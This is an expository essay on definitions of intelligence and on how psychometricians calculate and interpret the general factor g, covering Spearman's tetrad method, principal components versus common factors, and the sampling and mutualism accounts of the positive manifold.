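# Is intelligence a property of an agent or a difference between agents? Definitions and measurement in humans, animals and AI

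## Two meanings of intelligence and three places it could lie

Intelligence is a broad name for abilities such as reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists measure it in people, biologists look for it in animals, and engineers try to build it into machines. Modern IQ (intelligence quotient) tests descend from a series of tasks that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised in France in 1905, at the government's request, to identify children who needed special schooling. The fields that use the word have never agreed on a definition. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviews six candidates, including IQ scores, earning reward, adapting to an environment and the ability to predict, and judges prediction the best of them, though still in need of revision.

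Much of the disagreement comes from two different meanings, which usually travel together and sometimes don't.

### Test scores and goals

One meaning of intelligence is measured general ability, which is doing well on many different mental tests. This meaning rests on a fact about groups, that people who do better than average on vocabulary questions also tend to do better at mental arithmetic and shape puzzles. Statisticians express such a tendency as a correlation, a number near 1 when high scores on one test go with high scores on the other, near 0 when scores on one don't help predict scores on the other, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. A correlation can be calculated only for a group, not from one person's two scores. Because mental tests tend to correlate with one another, psychologists can summarise much of the pattern with a single statistical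 dimension called a general factor. They call the human one *g*.

The other meaning is goal-directed competence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls this kind of definition reasonable for humans but says it is a mistake to transfer it to machines. His objection is about what engineers should build, not what the word means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, looked for what many published definitions have in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Because their definition requires a wide range, a program that plays superb chess but does nothing else is not very intelligent by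 their standard, though Russell's wording makes it highly intelligent within that game. Researchers have since quantified goal-directed competence with measures such as universal intelligence and optimization power.

An agent is anything whose behaviour we can usefully describe as steering toward some outcomes and away from others. Its will is the set of outcomes it steers toward, whether or not it is conscious or has free choice.

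On those terms a bacterium can be an agent, and Russell uses *E. coli* as an example. When it rotates its flagella, the whip-like threads on its surface, in one direction, it tumbles; when it rotates them in the other, they twine into a propeller and it swims straight. If it alternated between the two blindly, Russell writes, nobody would call it particularly intelligent. But it swims longer and tumbles less when it senses glucose increasing, and does the opposite when glucose is decreasing, so it finds food. Russell doesn't discount this behaviour because evolution built it into the bacterium's genes, since evolution also built the basic design of the human brain into human genes. In both cases the genes supply a mechanism whose behaviour varies with what it perceives. The bacterium takes no vocabulary test, so it has no score for general ability, rather than a low one. Binet, the pioneer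 of intelligence testing, seems to have been comfortable with both uses of the word. According to *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, he also wrote a short text on protozoa, which are single-celled organisms, and concluded that they were intelligent.

The opposite case is a patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He had been prudent and responsible until, at 35, he had surgery for a brain tumour that left damage on both sides of his frontal lobes (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). After the operation his IQ was above 130 and he did well on tests of verbal fluency (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022, *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*), but he could no longer do his job as an accountant, and simple tasks took him hours. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he divorced twice in two years, failed at several jobs, went bankrupt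 after a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation, and took two hours or more to choose a restaurant. One suggested explanation is that daily life lacks the clear rules of a test.

EVR is one man, and the research on patients like him is thin. Newstead and colleagues searched for everything on the pattern and found 28 documents. Nearly half of the academic texts from after 2000 were position articles that relied on a handful of case studies from 1936 to 1986. This evidence is enough to show that someone can be intelligent in one sense but not the other, though it is a poor basis for estimating how often that happens. In most people the two overlap. Even Sternberg (2021), a psychologist who thinks IQ tests miss a great deal, accepts in *Adaptive Intelligence* that general intelligence correlates with many real-world outcomes.

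Chen recalls a similar problem with the word "probability". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that some writers used it to mean the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and others to mean how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both, and that people who didn't specify which one they meant were bound to run into trouble. Chen hopes for a better outcome with intelligence, so that "more intelligent" would mean the same thing for two people, two programs, or a person and a program, but the examples of the bacterium and the accountant give us reason not to assume that it does.

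### In the agent, in a population, or between agents

Under either meaning, intelligence could lie in the agent, as mass does in a stone. It could also lie in a population, as a rank does, or between agents, as an advantage does.

Philosophers call a property intrinsic when a thing has it purely because of how that thing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives a test, due to David Lewis: imagine a perfect duplicate of the thing in different surroundings. A duplicate stone on the Moon has the same mass as the original and about a sixth of its weight, so mass is intrinsic and weight isn't. Weight is relational, in the sense that it depends on something outside the stone. So is being a widow. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became one, and nothing about her had to change. (Strictly, "relational" is not the opposite of "intrinsic".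 Having longer legs than arms is a relation, but both ends of it are in the same body.)

A rank can change the way Xanthippe's status did. The third-fastest runner in a club becomes the second-fastest when a faster rival moves away. IQ scores behave like ranks, because testers set 100 at the average of a reference group, and a score of 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of that group. An advantage involves fewer parties than a rank. A chess player has an advantage over a particular opponent and loses it if the opponent improves enough, even if the player is as good as before.

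A comparison can still depend on a property that each thing has on its own. One stone is heavier than another because of the mass each has. Likewise, the runners' ranks depend on the speeds each could reach running alone.

The middle position is that intelligence is a disposition, a property that a thing has all along but shows only under certain conditions. Salt in a dry jar has the property of solubility, even though chemists define solubility by what would happen in water. Philosophers call the condition (being put into water) the stimulus, the event (dissolving) the manifestation, and the structure in the salt that makes it dissolve the causal basis. Goal-directed competence fits this pattern well. The stimulus is a goal and an environment, the manifestation is success, and the causal basis is whatever in the agent produces it. The essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* takes roughly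 this view, treating intelligence as a capacity of systems and a resource for solving problems. It adds that there may be two capacities, since people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do, and AI developers typically separate learning from doing.

If intelligence is a disposition, like fragility, it can be present even when it doesn't show. A fragile glass in good packaging won't break when struck, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, many philosophers would say that it is still fragile and that the packaging masks its fragility. Similarly, a bad result in a noisy examination room need not mean that the ability is missing. Different fragile things can also have different causal bases, such as an irregular atomic structure in one and weak bonds between molecules in another. A person and a program could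 therefore share a disposition without sharing any machinery.

The idea doesn't settle whether the property is wholly inside the agent. Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature always have the same dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key challenges this view. The key can open his front door, but it loses that disposition if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key keeps the only disposition that matters, which is to open locks of a certain type. Jennifer McKitrick doesn't accept this reply, and lists other dispositions that seem to depend on surroundings, including vulnerability and visibility. For example, a city becomes more vulnerable when its neighbour buys artillery. Intelligence could be like solubility and belong to the agent alone, or like vulnerability and change whenever the agent's opponents do.

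In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis repeats C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, with two things producing one response together. Salt dissolves in water because salt is disposed to dissolve in water and water is disposed to dissolve salt. A win at chess likewise comes from one player's strength and the other's weakness, and an observer can't tell from a single game how much each contributed.

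### A differential between wills

A more radical claim is that intelligence is only a differential between wills. The argument is that people never observe intelligence directly, only that things turned out the way some agent was steering them. An agent that steered toward nothing would therefore give them no evidence of its intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2006) accept this last point in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they write that without any objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences.

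An outcome that matches an agent's will is evidence of intelligence only if something stood in the way, either another agent with other aims or a world that would otherwise have turned out differently. A boulder with the "goal" of reaching the valley floor shows no intelligence by getting there, because it was going there anyway. So people always observe a margin, the extent to which one agent's aims prevailed. This margin changes with the opponent even when the agent stays the same, and between two equally strong grandmasters it averages out to zero. If every observation is of a difference, then there is nothing to measure in an agent alone, and asking how intelligent it is resembles asking how far away London is without saying from where.

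Most of this is hard to dispute, but the last step is doubtful because it moves from how intelligence shows itself to what it is. A balance shows only which of two stones is heavier, yet each stone has a mass. Voltage supports the claim better, because a voltmeter reads the difference between two points and a single point has no voltage until someone picks a reference. The question is whether intelligence is more like mass or voltage. Mass is useful without any comparison, since it determines how hard one must push a single stone to get it moving. Intelligence would be like mass if one could establish some fact about an agent without a rival and use it to predict how the agent will do against new opponents and on new problems. Whether test scores or contest ratings come close to this is an empirical question.

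The claim's clause about the indifferent world also creates a problem. Without that clause, a bacterium finding glucose or a mathematician finding a proof would show no intelligence. But these cases involve only one will, so the difference is between what happened with the agent and what would have happened without it. The claim is then hard to distinguish from the view that intelligence is a disposition.

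Sternberg locates intelligence partly outside the agent, in tasks and situations. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he doubted that *g* was the best way to define intelligence as adaptation to the environment. By 2021 he was arguing that intelligence is not in the person but in the interaction between person, task and situation. Conventional tests use a narrow range of school-like problems, usually with a time limit and in a room set aside for testing. The same people might score differently if they thought their future depended on the result, or if the room were hot and noisy. He also points to the rise in IQ of roughly 30 points over the twentieth century in every country that researchers studied. The rise was too fast for genetic change, and he reads it as abilities adjusting to what schools and jobs demanded.

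These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but weaker reasons to conclude that intelligence lies outside the person. A noisy room could mask an ability, and a century of schooling could have changed the people who went through it. Sternberg describes intelligence as a match between abilities and situations, which still places the abilities in the person. He suggests replacing the single score with a spread of a person's responses under different conditions, which would be a fair description of a disposition with many stimuli.

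### Who measures, and with what

Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that intelligence is always something that someone measures, with a particular yardstick and for particular purposes. He compares it to information, which can be defined as a reduction in uncertainty, but the uncertainty is always somebody's. The concept grew out of comparisons among humans, and researchers then extended it to other species and later to machines. When animals are tested, humans still choose the tasks and the rewards. The tester decides what counts as success, and the creature taking the test may have other goals.

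Bruiger also thinks that people are too quick to infer an inner capacity from behaviour. He cites Molière's joke about the sleeping potion that works because of its "dormitive principle". That criticism applies to any disposition whose causal basis nobody knows, but it no longer applies once someone finds the basis, as chemists have for salt's solubility.

People also measure length with yardsticks, for their own purposes, and this doesn't make length a relation between a plank and a carpenter. But switching from inches to centimetres never changes which of two planks is longer, whereas switching measures of intelligence can change who ranks higher. EVR would score higher on an IQ test than a man of average IQ who keeps his job and pays his bills, but the other man would rank higher on a record of goals achieved. The choice of yardstick therefore affects more than the units. Bruiger prefers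 a biological standard, the ability to survive, but every living species meets it, so it doesn't help much in comparing them.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It argues that measuring agency requires first choosing a reference frame, which fixes where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The choice of goals matters most when we talk about wills. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if its goal were 20 degrees, and any given behaviour fits more than one goal. EVR's bankruptcy could mean that he failed at what he used to want or that he had come to want other things.

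Abel and colleagues leave open what follows for intelligence. Goal-directed competence almost certainly depends on a frame of reference too, since nobody can score success without first saying what counts as success. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes looking instead at how a system processes information, with agency possible only in the highest of three classes. The objection seems too strong. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, yet once people agree on the frame, the speed doesn't depend on their opinions. But physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have not yet given even a formal definition of a frame for agency.

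## How g is calculated from test scores

Psychologists have had a formal method for calculating measured general ability, unlike agency, for more than a century. They give several tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and then work out how much of those correlations a single number per person could account for.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman started this line of work with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which drew much of its evidence from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He took each boy's place in classics, French, English and mathematics, and adjusted it for age. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and the school supplied a ranking for musical ability. He had all six measures for 22 boys who took music lessons. All 15 correlations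 between pairs of measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists call this result, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold.

Classics had the highest correlations with the other measures, followed by French, English, mathematics, pitch and music. With one small exception, each measure's correlations with the rest fell in that same order. Spearman explained this pattern by proposing that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and that each also needs something specific to itself. In his account, classics depends heavily on the shared part and music much less.

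Random measurement errors make a correlation look weaker than it is, so Spearman corrected for them with a formula he devised. Among 24 village children, the corrected correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination came out slightly above 1. No true correlation can exceed 1, so this result mostly shows how rough an estimate from 24 children is. Spearman averaged it with other estimates and concluded that the correspondence between the two was practically perfect. He was more cautious about his general law, which he said needed "a much vaster corroborative basis".

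### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea becomes a model once the scores are on a common footing. For each test, subtract the group's average from everyone's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every test then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model is:

score on test *j* = (loading of test *j* × *g*) + a part specific to test *j*

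Each person has one value of *g* for all the tests, and each test has one loading for all the people. The specific part covers whatever else the test requires, along with luck on the day. The model assumes this part is unrelated to *g* and to the specific parts of the other tests.

The correlation between two standardised tests is the average, across people, of one score multiplied by the other. Multiplying out the two formulas gives four terms. Three contain a specific part and average to zero, because the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other. The fourth is the product of the two loadings and *g* squared. Because *g* is also standardised, *g* squared averages 1, so the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings.

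Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, shape puzzles 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. The model then predicts these correlations:

| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Shape puzzles (0.6) | Digit memory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from *g*. Here *g* accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in vocabulary scores and 25 per cent in digit memory scores.

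In practice, researchers have the correlations and need to find the loadings. To find vocabulary's loading, they can multiply its correlations with arithmetic and shapes, then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and shapes, which gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of arithmetic and shapes cancel, so 0.64 is the square of vocabulary's loading, and the loading is 0.8. Replacing either arithmetic or shapes with digit memory gives the same answer. With real scores the answers differ a little, so researchers use software to find the loadings that most closely reproduce the whole table of correlations.

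The model can also fail to fit the data, and *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927) explains how to check. Four tests can be sorted into two pairs in three ways. Under the model, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same product each way, here 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168. Spearman called the difference between two such products a tetrad difference. He held that each score can be divided into a general and a specific part if, and only if, every tetrad difference in the table is zero. Such a division describes the scores but does not explain why the tests correlate.

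The check needs at least four tests. With three tests, there are three correlations and three loadings, so some set of loadings will usually fit the correlations perfectly, whether or not a single common factor underlies the scores.

### Components and common factors

Many researchers instead calculate *g* as the first principal component. This is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible from person to person. (The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variation.) A component summarizes the scores without modeling how they arose, so it includes some of what is specific to each test, whereas a common factor has to account only for what the tests share.

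Principal component analysis uses a correlation table with 1s on the diagonal, where each test is correlated with itself, so it includes all of each test's variance. Factor analysis replaces each 1 with the test's communality, which is the portion of its variance that the common factors explain.

This changes the results a good deal. In the four-test example, the common factor accounts for 43.5 per cent of the total variance, which is the average of the squared loadings. The first principal component of the same table accounts for about 57 per cent, and the tests' loadings on it are also higher, at 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65.

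Real data show the same gap. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* (Ciobanu, Stankov and colleagues, 2023) analysed nine short touchscreen tests taken by 3,425 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first component accounted for 31.8 per cent of the variance and a single common factor for 23.8 per cent. Some of the raw correlations were negative only because three tests counted errors or time taken, so lower scores were better. With those three reversed, all 36 correlations are positive.

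A person's component score can be calculated exactly because it is a sum of their test scores. Their score on the common factor can only be estimated, because nobody can see how much of their vocabulary score, for example, came from *g* and how much from the part specific to that test.

### Why the percentage of variance can mislead

Researchers often report the strength of a general factor as the percentage of variance it explains. That percentage depends partly on how many tests they used.

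Suppose that *k* tests all correlate with one another at the same value *r*, which is zero or more. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is *k*. No test stands out, so the first component can weight them all equally. The variance of the plain sum of the scores is *k* (from the tests' own variances) plus *k*(*k* − 1)*r* (from each test's correlation with each of the others). Making the squared weights add up to 1 divides this by *k*, which leaves 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. As a share of the total variance, the first component therefore takes:

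(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For three unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is 33 per cent. Four tests that correlate at only 0.18 give 38.5 per cent. Most of that figure comes from having only four tests, so a general factor that "explains 38 per cent of the variance" does not necessarily indicate a strong common ability.

The same formula can be written as *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. The first term is the share of the variance that a common factor would account for, and the second is the extra share that the component accounts for because it includes the tests' specific parts. With 50 tests the second term is almost zero, but with three or four it can be larger than *r*.

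Two analyses of UK Biobank happen to illustrate the problem. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* reports a first component that accounts for 34 per cent of the variance in 11 tests. *Diet and general cognitive ability in the UK Biobank dataset* also reports 34 per cent, from five tests that 48,749 people took. By the formula, the average correlation was about 0.27 in the first case and only about 0.18 in the second. (Real correlations are never all equal, but the approximation is good. The formula gives 31 per cent for the nine tests that Ciobanu and colleagues used, against the actual 31.8.)

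A percentage of variance therefore means little without *k* and *r*. It also depends on whether it is for a component or a common factor, and on who took the tests. Older people tend to do worse on many of these tests, so a sample that mixes ages will show higher correlations for that reason alone. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) corrected for age and sex in a sample aged 44 to 81, and their common factor then accounted for a third of the variance in four tests. Selecting people of similar ability lowers the correlations. Researchers at Columbia University had found almost no correlation between laboratory tests and students' marks, and Spearman suggested in 1904 that one reason was that selection had made the students more alike in ability than schoolchildren.

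### How general the human finding is

The positive manifold itself is very robust. Ciobanu and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.29 from the psychologist John Carroll's reanalysis of many studies, with a first component that accounted for about 35 per cent of the variance. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post that defends *g* against its critics, reports that twins and their relatives in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart took 42 tests from three separate batteries, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive. The test designers could hardly have arranged for their tests to correlate with those in the other batteries.

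Most of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, collected 97 samples from elsewhere, with 52,340 people in total. They ran a factor analysis on each sample, using two methods to decide how many factors to keep. A single factor emerged from 71 samples. Another 23 samples produced several factors, which correlated well enough to produce one general factor above them. The first factor accounted for an average of 45.9 per cent of the variance (with a standard deviation of 12.9 points between samples), which is similar to Western results.

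Half of the samples had 170 people or fewer, and most consisted mainly of under-18s, as Warne pointed out in notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019). The strongest first factor explained 86.3 per cent of the variance, but it came from only four tests, three of them written tests of verbal content. Their correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.89. For four tests that all correlate at 0.8, the formula gives 85 per cent, so this result needs no special explanation. Some of the data came from researchers, including Sternberg, who doubt that *g* exists or matters much, but nearly all of their samples produced *g* too.

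*Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) compares the 45.9 per cent with a figure of 46.8 per cent from three learning tasks in about 29 bees. The similarity means very little, because the 45.9 per cent is an average over batteries of different sizes and so is a poor benchmark for any other figure.

The results from 31 countries also do not show that people in one country have more *g* than people in another. Warne and Burningham wrote that such a comparison would require measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group. They found that scores on different tests correlate within each sample, which does not establish measurement invariance.

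### Narrower abilities

One factor is rarely enough to reproduce a table of correlations, as Spearman knew from the start. At the preparatory school, two Latin exercises correlated with each other more than their relation to French could explain, and he calculated that about a quarter of what they shared was specific to Latin. He later gave the example of crossing out every *a* on a page and then every *e*. These tasks are so alike that their specific parts overlap, so the tetrad differences are no longer zero. Spearman called this kind of overlap a group factor.

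Psychologists now treat such factors as a separate layer. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), there is wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, such as memory span. Above them are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term working memory and processing speed. Carroll put *g* above these.

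To calculate a hierarchy, researchers first extract several factors and allow them to correlate. They then analyse the correlations between the factors, just as they did with the tests. If a matrix puzzle has a loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning, and fluid reasoning has a loading of 0.7 on *g*, the puzzle's loading on *g* is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Carroll did something similar with the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, whose designers wanted to measure nine broad abilities and gave *g* no role. All 29 tests correlated positively with one another, though the correlation for one pair was only 0.046. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* reports that Carroll's model had *g* and nine narrower factors, with loadings on *g* from 0.28 to 0.78, and that *g* accounted for 59 per cent of the common variance. Warne and Burningham's 46 per cent is not directly comparable, because it is a share of the total variance. Common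 variance leaves out everything specific to a single test, including error, so *g*'s share of it is bound to be larger than its share of the total.

The broad abilities in the middle of the hierarchy are less settled than g at the top. Ciobanu and colleagues sorted their nine tests in advance into fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. A three-factor model fit the data well, but its factors were two kinds of reasoning and speed, with the working memory tests on different factors. Nine brief tests are few for identifying three abilities, so this is weak evidence against the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. It does show that the broad abilities researchers find depend on which tests they include.

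### The indifference of the indicator

*g* is supposed to depend much less on the choice of tests. Spearman argued in 1927 that tests indicate a person's *g* equally well if they correlate equally highly with *g*. He called this the indifference of the indicator, and thought that even "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" would do. On this view, it doesn't matter what a test looks like or what its designer believed about intelligence.

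The one-factor model explains why. If a test has a loading of 0.6, its scores correlate with *g* at 0.6, which makes it a mediocre measure of *g*. But adding up the scores of ten such tests with unrelated specific parts makes the specific parts largely cancel out while the *g* parts accumulate, so the total correlates with *g* at 0.92. A total from ten entirely different tests with the same loadings would also correlate with *g* at 0.92, and the two totals would correlate with each other at 0.85. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* puts the typical correlation between the full scores of different IQ tests close to this, at around 0.8. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the *g* factors from two diverse batteries correlate highly when a large sample takes both.

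The diversity of the tests matters because ten vocabulary tests would share a verbal factor as well as *g*, and adding up their scores would strengthen both in the total.

Because of this indifference, *g* is defined by where to find it and not by what it is like, as Spearman admitted. A gambler can similarly bet on a card without seeing its face. Spearman wrote that the definition left open whether *g* deserves the name "intelligence".

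### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is usually a total of this kind, expressed as a position in the test's reference group, or norming sample. Suppose someone gets 40 questions right, and people of the same age in the norming sample averaged 28 with a standard deviation of 6. That person is two standard deviations above average. By convention, the average is set at 100 and each standard deviation counts as 15 points, so the person's IQ is 100 + 2 × 15 = 130.

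If the norming sample had averaged 34 instead, the same 40 correct answers would give an IQ of 115. As performance rises, publishers therefore have to collect new norms to keep the average IQ at 100.

Researchers sometimes create the same kind of score from their own data. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* describes doing this for groups from Mysore in India, Aberdeen in Scotland and UK Biobank. The researchers took the first principal component of each group's tests, standardised it, multiplied by 15 and added 100. A score of 100 is therefore the average for a person's own group. If one person in the Mysore group and one in the Aberdeen group both score 100, we can't tell from those scores whether they would do equally well on the same test.

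The scale has no true zero either. An IQ of 0 would be nearly seven standard deviations below the average, not an absence of ability, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with 70. Celsius has the same limitation, but physicists can convert it to kelvins, which start from a true zero. Psychologists have no such conversion for IQ, and *g* doesn't provide one. Its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 were conventions, fixed before anyone calculated a loading, and the correlations would be the same if everyone in the group had twice as much of the ability.

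## What g describes: a cause in each person or a pattern across people

Spearman's calculation summarises a table of correlations without identifying what produces them. He suspected that they came from a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Psychologists have since worked out at least three other ways the same correlations could arise, none of which requires a single quantity that some people have more of than others.

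### Four ways to get a positive manifold

The traditional explanation is a common cause. People differ in one quantity that affects how well they do on every test, so scores on different tests correlate. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g* after Spearman, thought it was a property of the brain rather than a mental skill. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural plasticity, among others, as the cause. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, agree that these all play a major role in intelligence but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*. A more recent candidate is the working of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, though the evidence for it is indirect.

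Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, thought that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated mental elements, which he called bonds. Tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and being strong in one tells us nothing about being strong in another. One test uses 600 of them, picked at random, and another uses 500. About 300 will be in both. If each score is the sum of its elements, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes:

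300 / √(600 × 500) = 0.55

This equals √0.6 × √0.5. Each test therefore behaves as if its loading were the square root of the share of elements it uses, and Spearman's tetrad differences are about zero. A factor analysis would find one general factor even though the mind has a thousand separate causes.

Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to sampling theory, which van der Maas and colleagues list. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though they ought to use few elements. Scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate highly, whereas repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. These are good objections to purely random sampling, but they are weaker if the elements are organised in some way.

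Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed an organised version of this idea in *Process Overlap Theory*. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, all tests draw on one pool of general-purpose processes, so scores on them all correlate. Tests of similar content also share more specialised processes, so verbal tests, for example, cluster together. The general processes include those that control attention, and they can act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of a puzzle halfway through will fail it even with excellent spatial skills. On this theory an IQ score is an index of several abilities, much as a share index summarises the share prices of many companies without causing any of them to rise. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that talk of a general factor creates an "illusion of explanation", because the factor sounds psychological but is purely statistical.

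Van der Maas and colleagues propose mutualism, in which abilities correlate because they help each other develop. A better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish could all occur together because each helps the others, without a "lake factor" causing them all.

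In their model, each ability grows quickly and then levels off. Each has its own limit, set by biology, and the limits are unrelated to one another. But every ability also gets a boost from the others, so in the simplest version it levels off at:

final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the final levels of the other abilities)

With 16 abilities there are 16 such equations. Solving them together gives:

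final level = (own limit + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Each of a person's abilities depends on the sum of the limits, so the abilities correlate across people. The formula gives a correlation of 0.51. In a simulation of 1,000 people, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. When van der Maas and colleagues removed the boosts, the correlations disappeared. All the abilities still tended to correlate positively when almost a fifth of the links between them were harmful.

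The sum of the limits serves as *g* here. Because it is only a sum, two people may have the same total for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of strong language skills.

### What evidence could tell them apart

More factor analysis of test scores won't settle this. Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated a common-cause version, in which the limits on different abilities were correlated but the abilities didn't boost one another, and the results looked almost the same. They point out that the simplest mutualism model and a one-factor model with equal loadings are statistically equivalent, so any table of correlations that fits one will fit the other.

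*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* argues that if *g* were just a sum of whatever abilities a battery happens to include, different batteries should give different *g*s. In the Minnesota twin sample, however, the *g* factors from three separate IQ batteries were statistically indistinguishable. This argument works against a theory with a handful of large, separate abilities, but not against Thomson's. If each battery samples widely from the same thousand elements, their general factors will all approximate the total of those elements, so they will agree.

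Evidence from development is more promising, since the theories make different claims about it. Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that children's scores in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their scores at 18. The correlation rose through childhood and was quite high from about 11. Mutualism predicts this pattern, because the final levels depend on the limits and not on where a child started. A common cause could also fit the pattern if tests for babies measure different things from tests for adults, so this is modest support for mutualism at best.

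Mutualism also predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability will later gain more in others. Researchers have reported such effects in both directions between vocabulary and reading, but these could exist alongside a common cause. Experiments would be better evidence. If teaching vocabulary to randomly chosen children also made their reasoning grow faster, that would strongly support a link between the two abilities, but it wouldn't show that such links are strong enough to produce the whole positive manifold.

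The theories also predict different findings in neuroscience and genetics. If there is a common cause, researchers should eventually identify it. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) says that if mutualism is right, looking for *g* in the brain or the genes is useless. Nobody has found a single cause in a century, which is some evidence that there isn't one, but measurements of the living brain are still crude.

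The explanations can also be combined, since abilities could both have partly correlated limits and help one another. Some defenders of *g* don't see the newer theories as rivals. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) treats process overlap as an attempt to answer a question *g* theorists have been asking since 1904. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, thought there was too little evidence to choose among the many proposed explanations, and that still seems right.

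### A population of clones

Whichever explanation is correct, there is an argument that *g* is not a property of a person. In a population of Einstein clones with identical upbringings, everyone would get the same excellent score on every test, so there would be no correlations between tests and no *g*. If luck made the scores vary a little, luck on one test would be unrelated to luck on another, so a factor analysis would still find no *g*. The same would be true of clones of someone who failed every test.

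The same thing happens to a lesser degree in ordinary samples. In the earlier example with four tests, vocabulary and arithmetic correlated at 0.56. In a second group whose standard deviation on *g* was half as large, the correlation would be only 0.24 if the parts specific to each test varied as before. The people in the second group need not be less able than those in the first.

*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2009) argues that findings about differences between people have no meaning where there are no differences. Its main example is heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. If the heritability of height is 80 per cent, that doesn't mean a two-metre man owes 1.6 metres to his genes and the rest to his diet. If he were the last person alive, he would still be two metres tall, but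 height would have no heritability because there would be no variation to explain.

Jensen agreed about *g*. He wrote that the psychology of intelligence could in theory be based on the study of one person, but that *g* "could never have been discovered with N = 1". He was less careful in interviews, where, as Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues note, he spoke of a person's *g* as a cause of their success at work.

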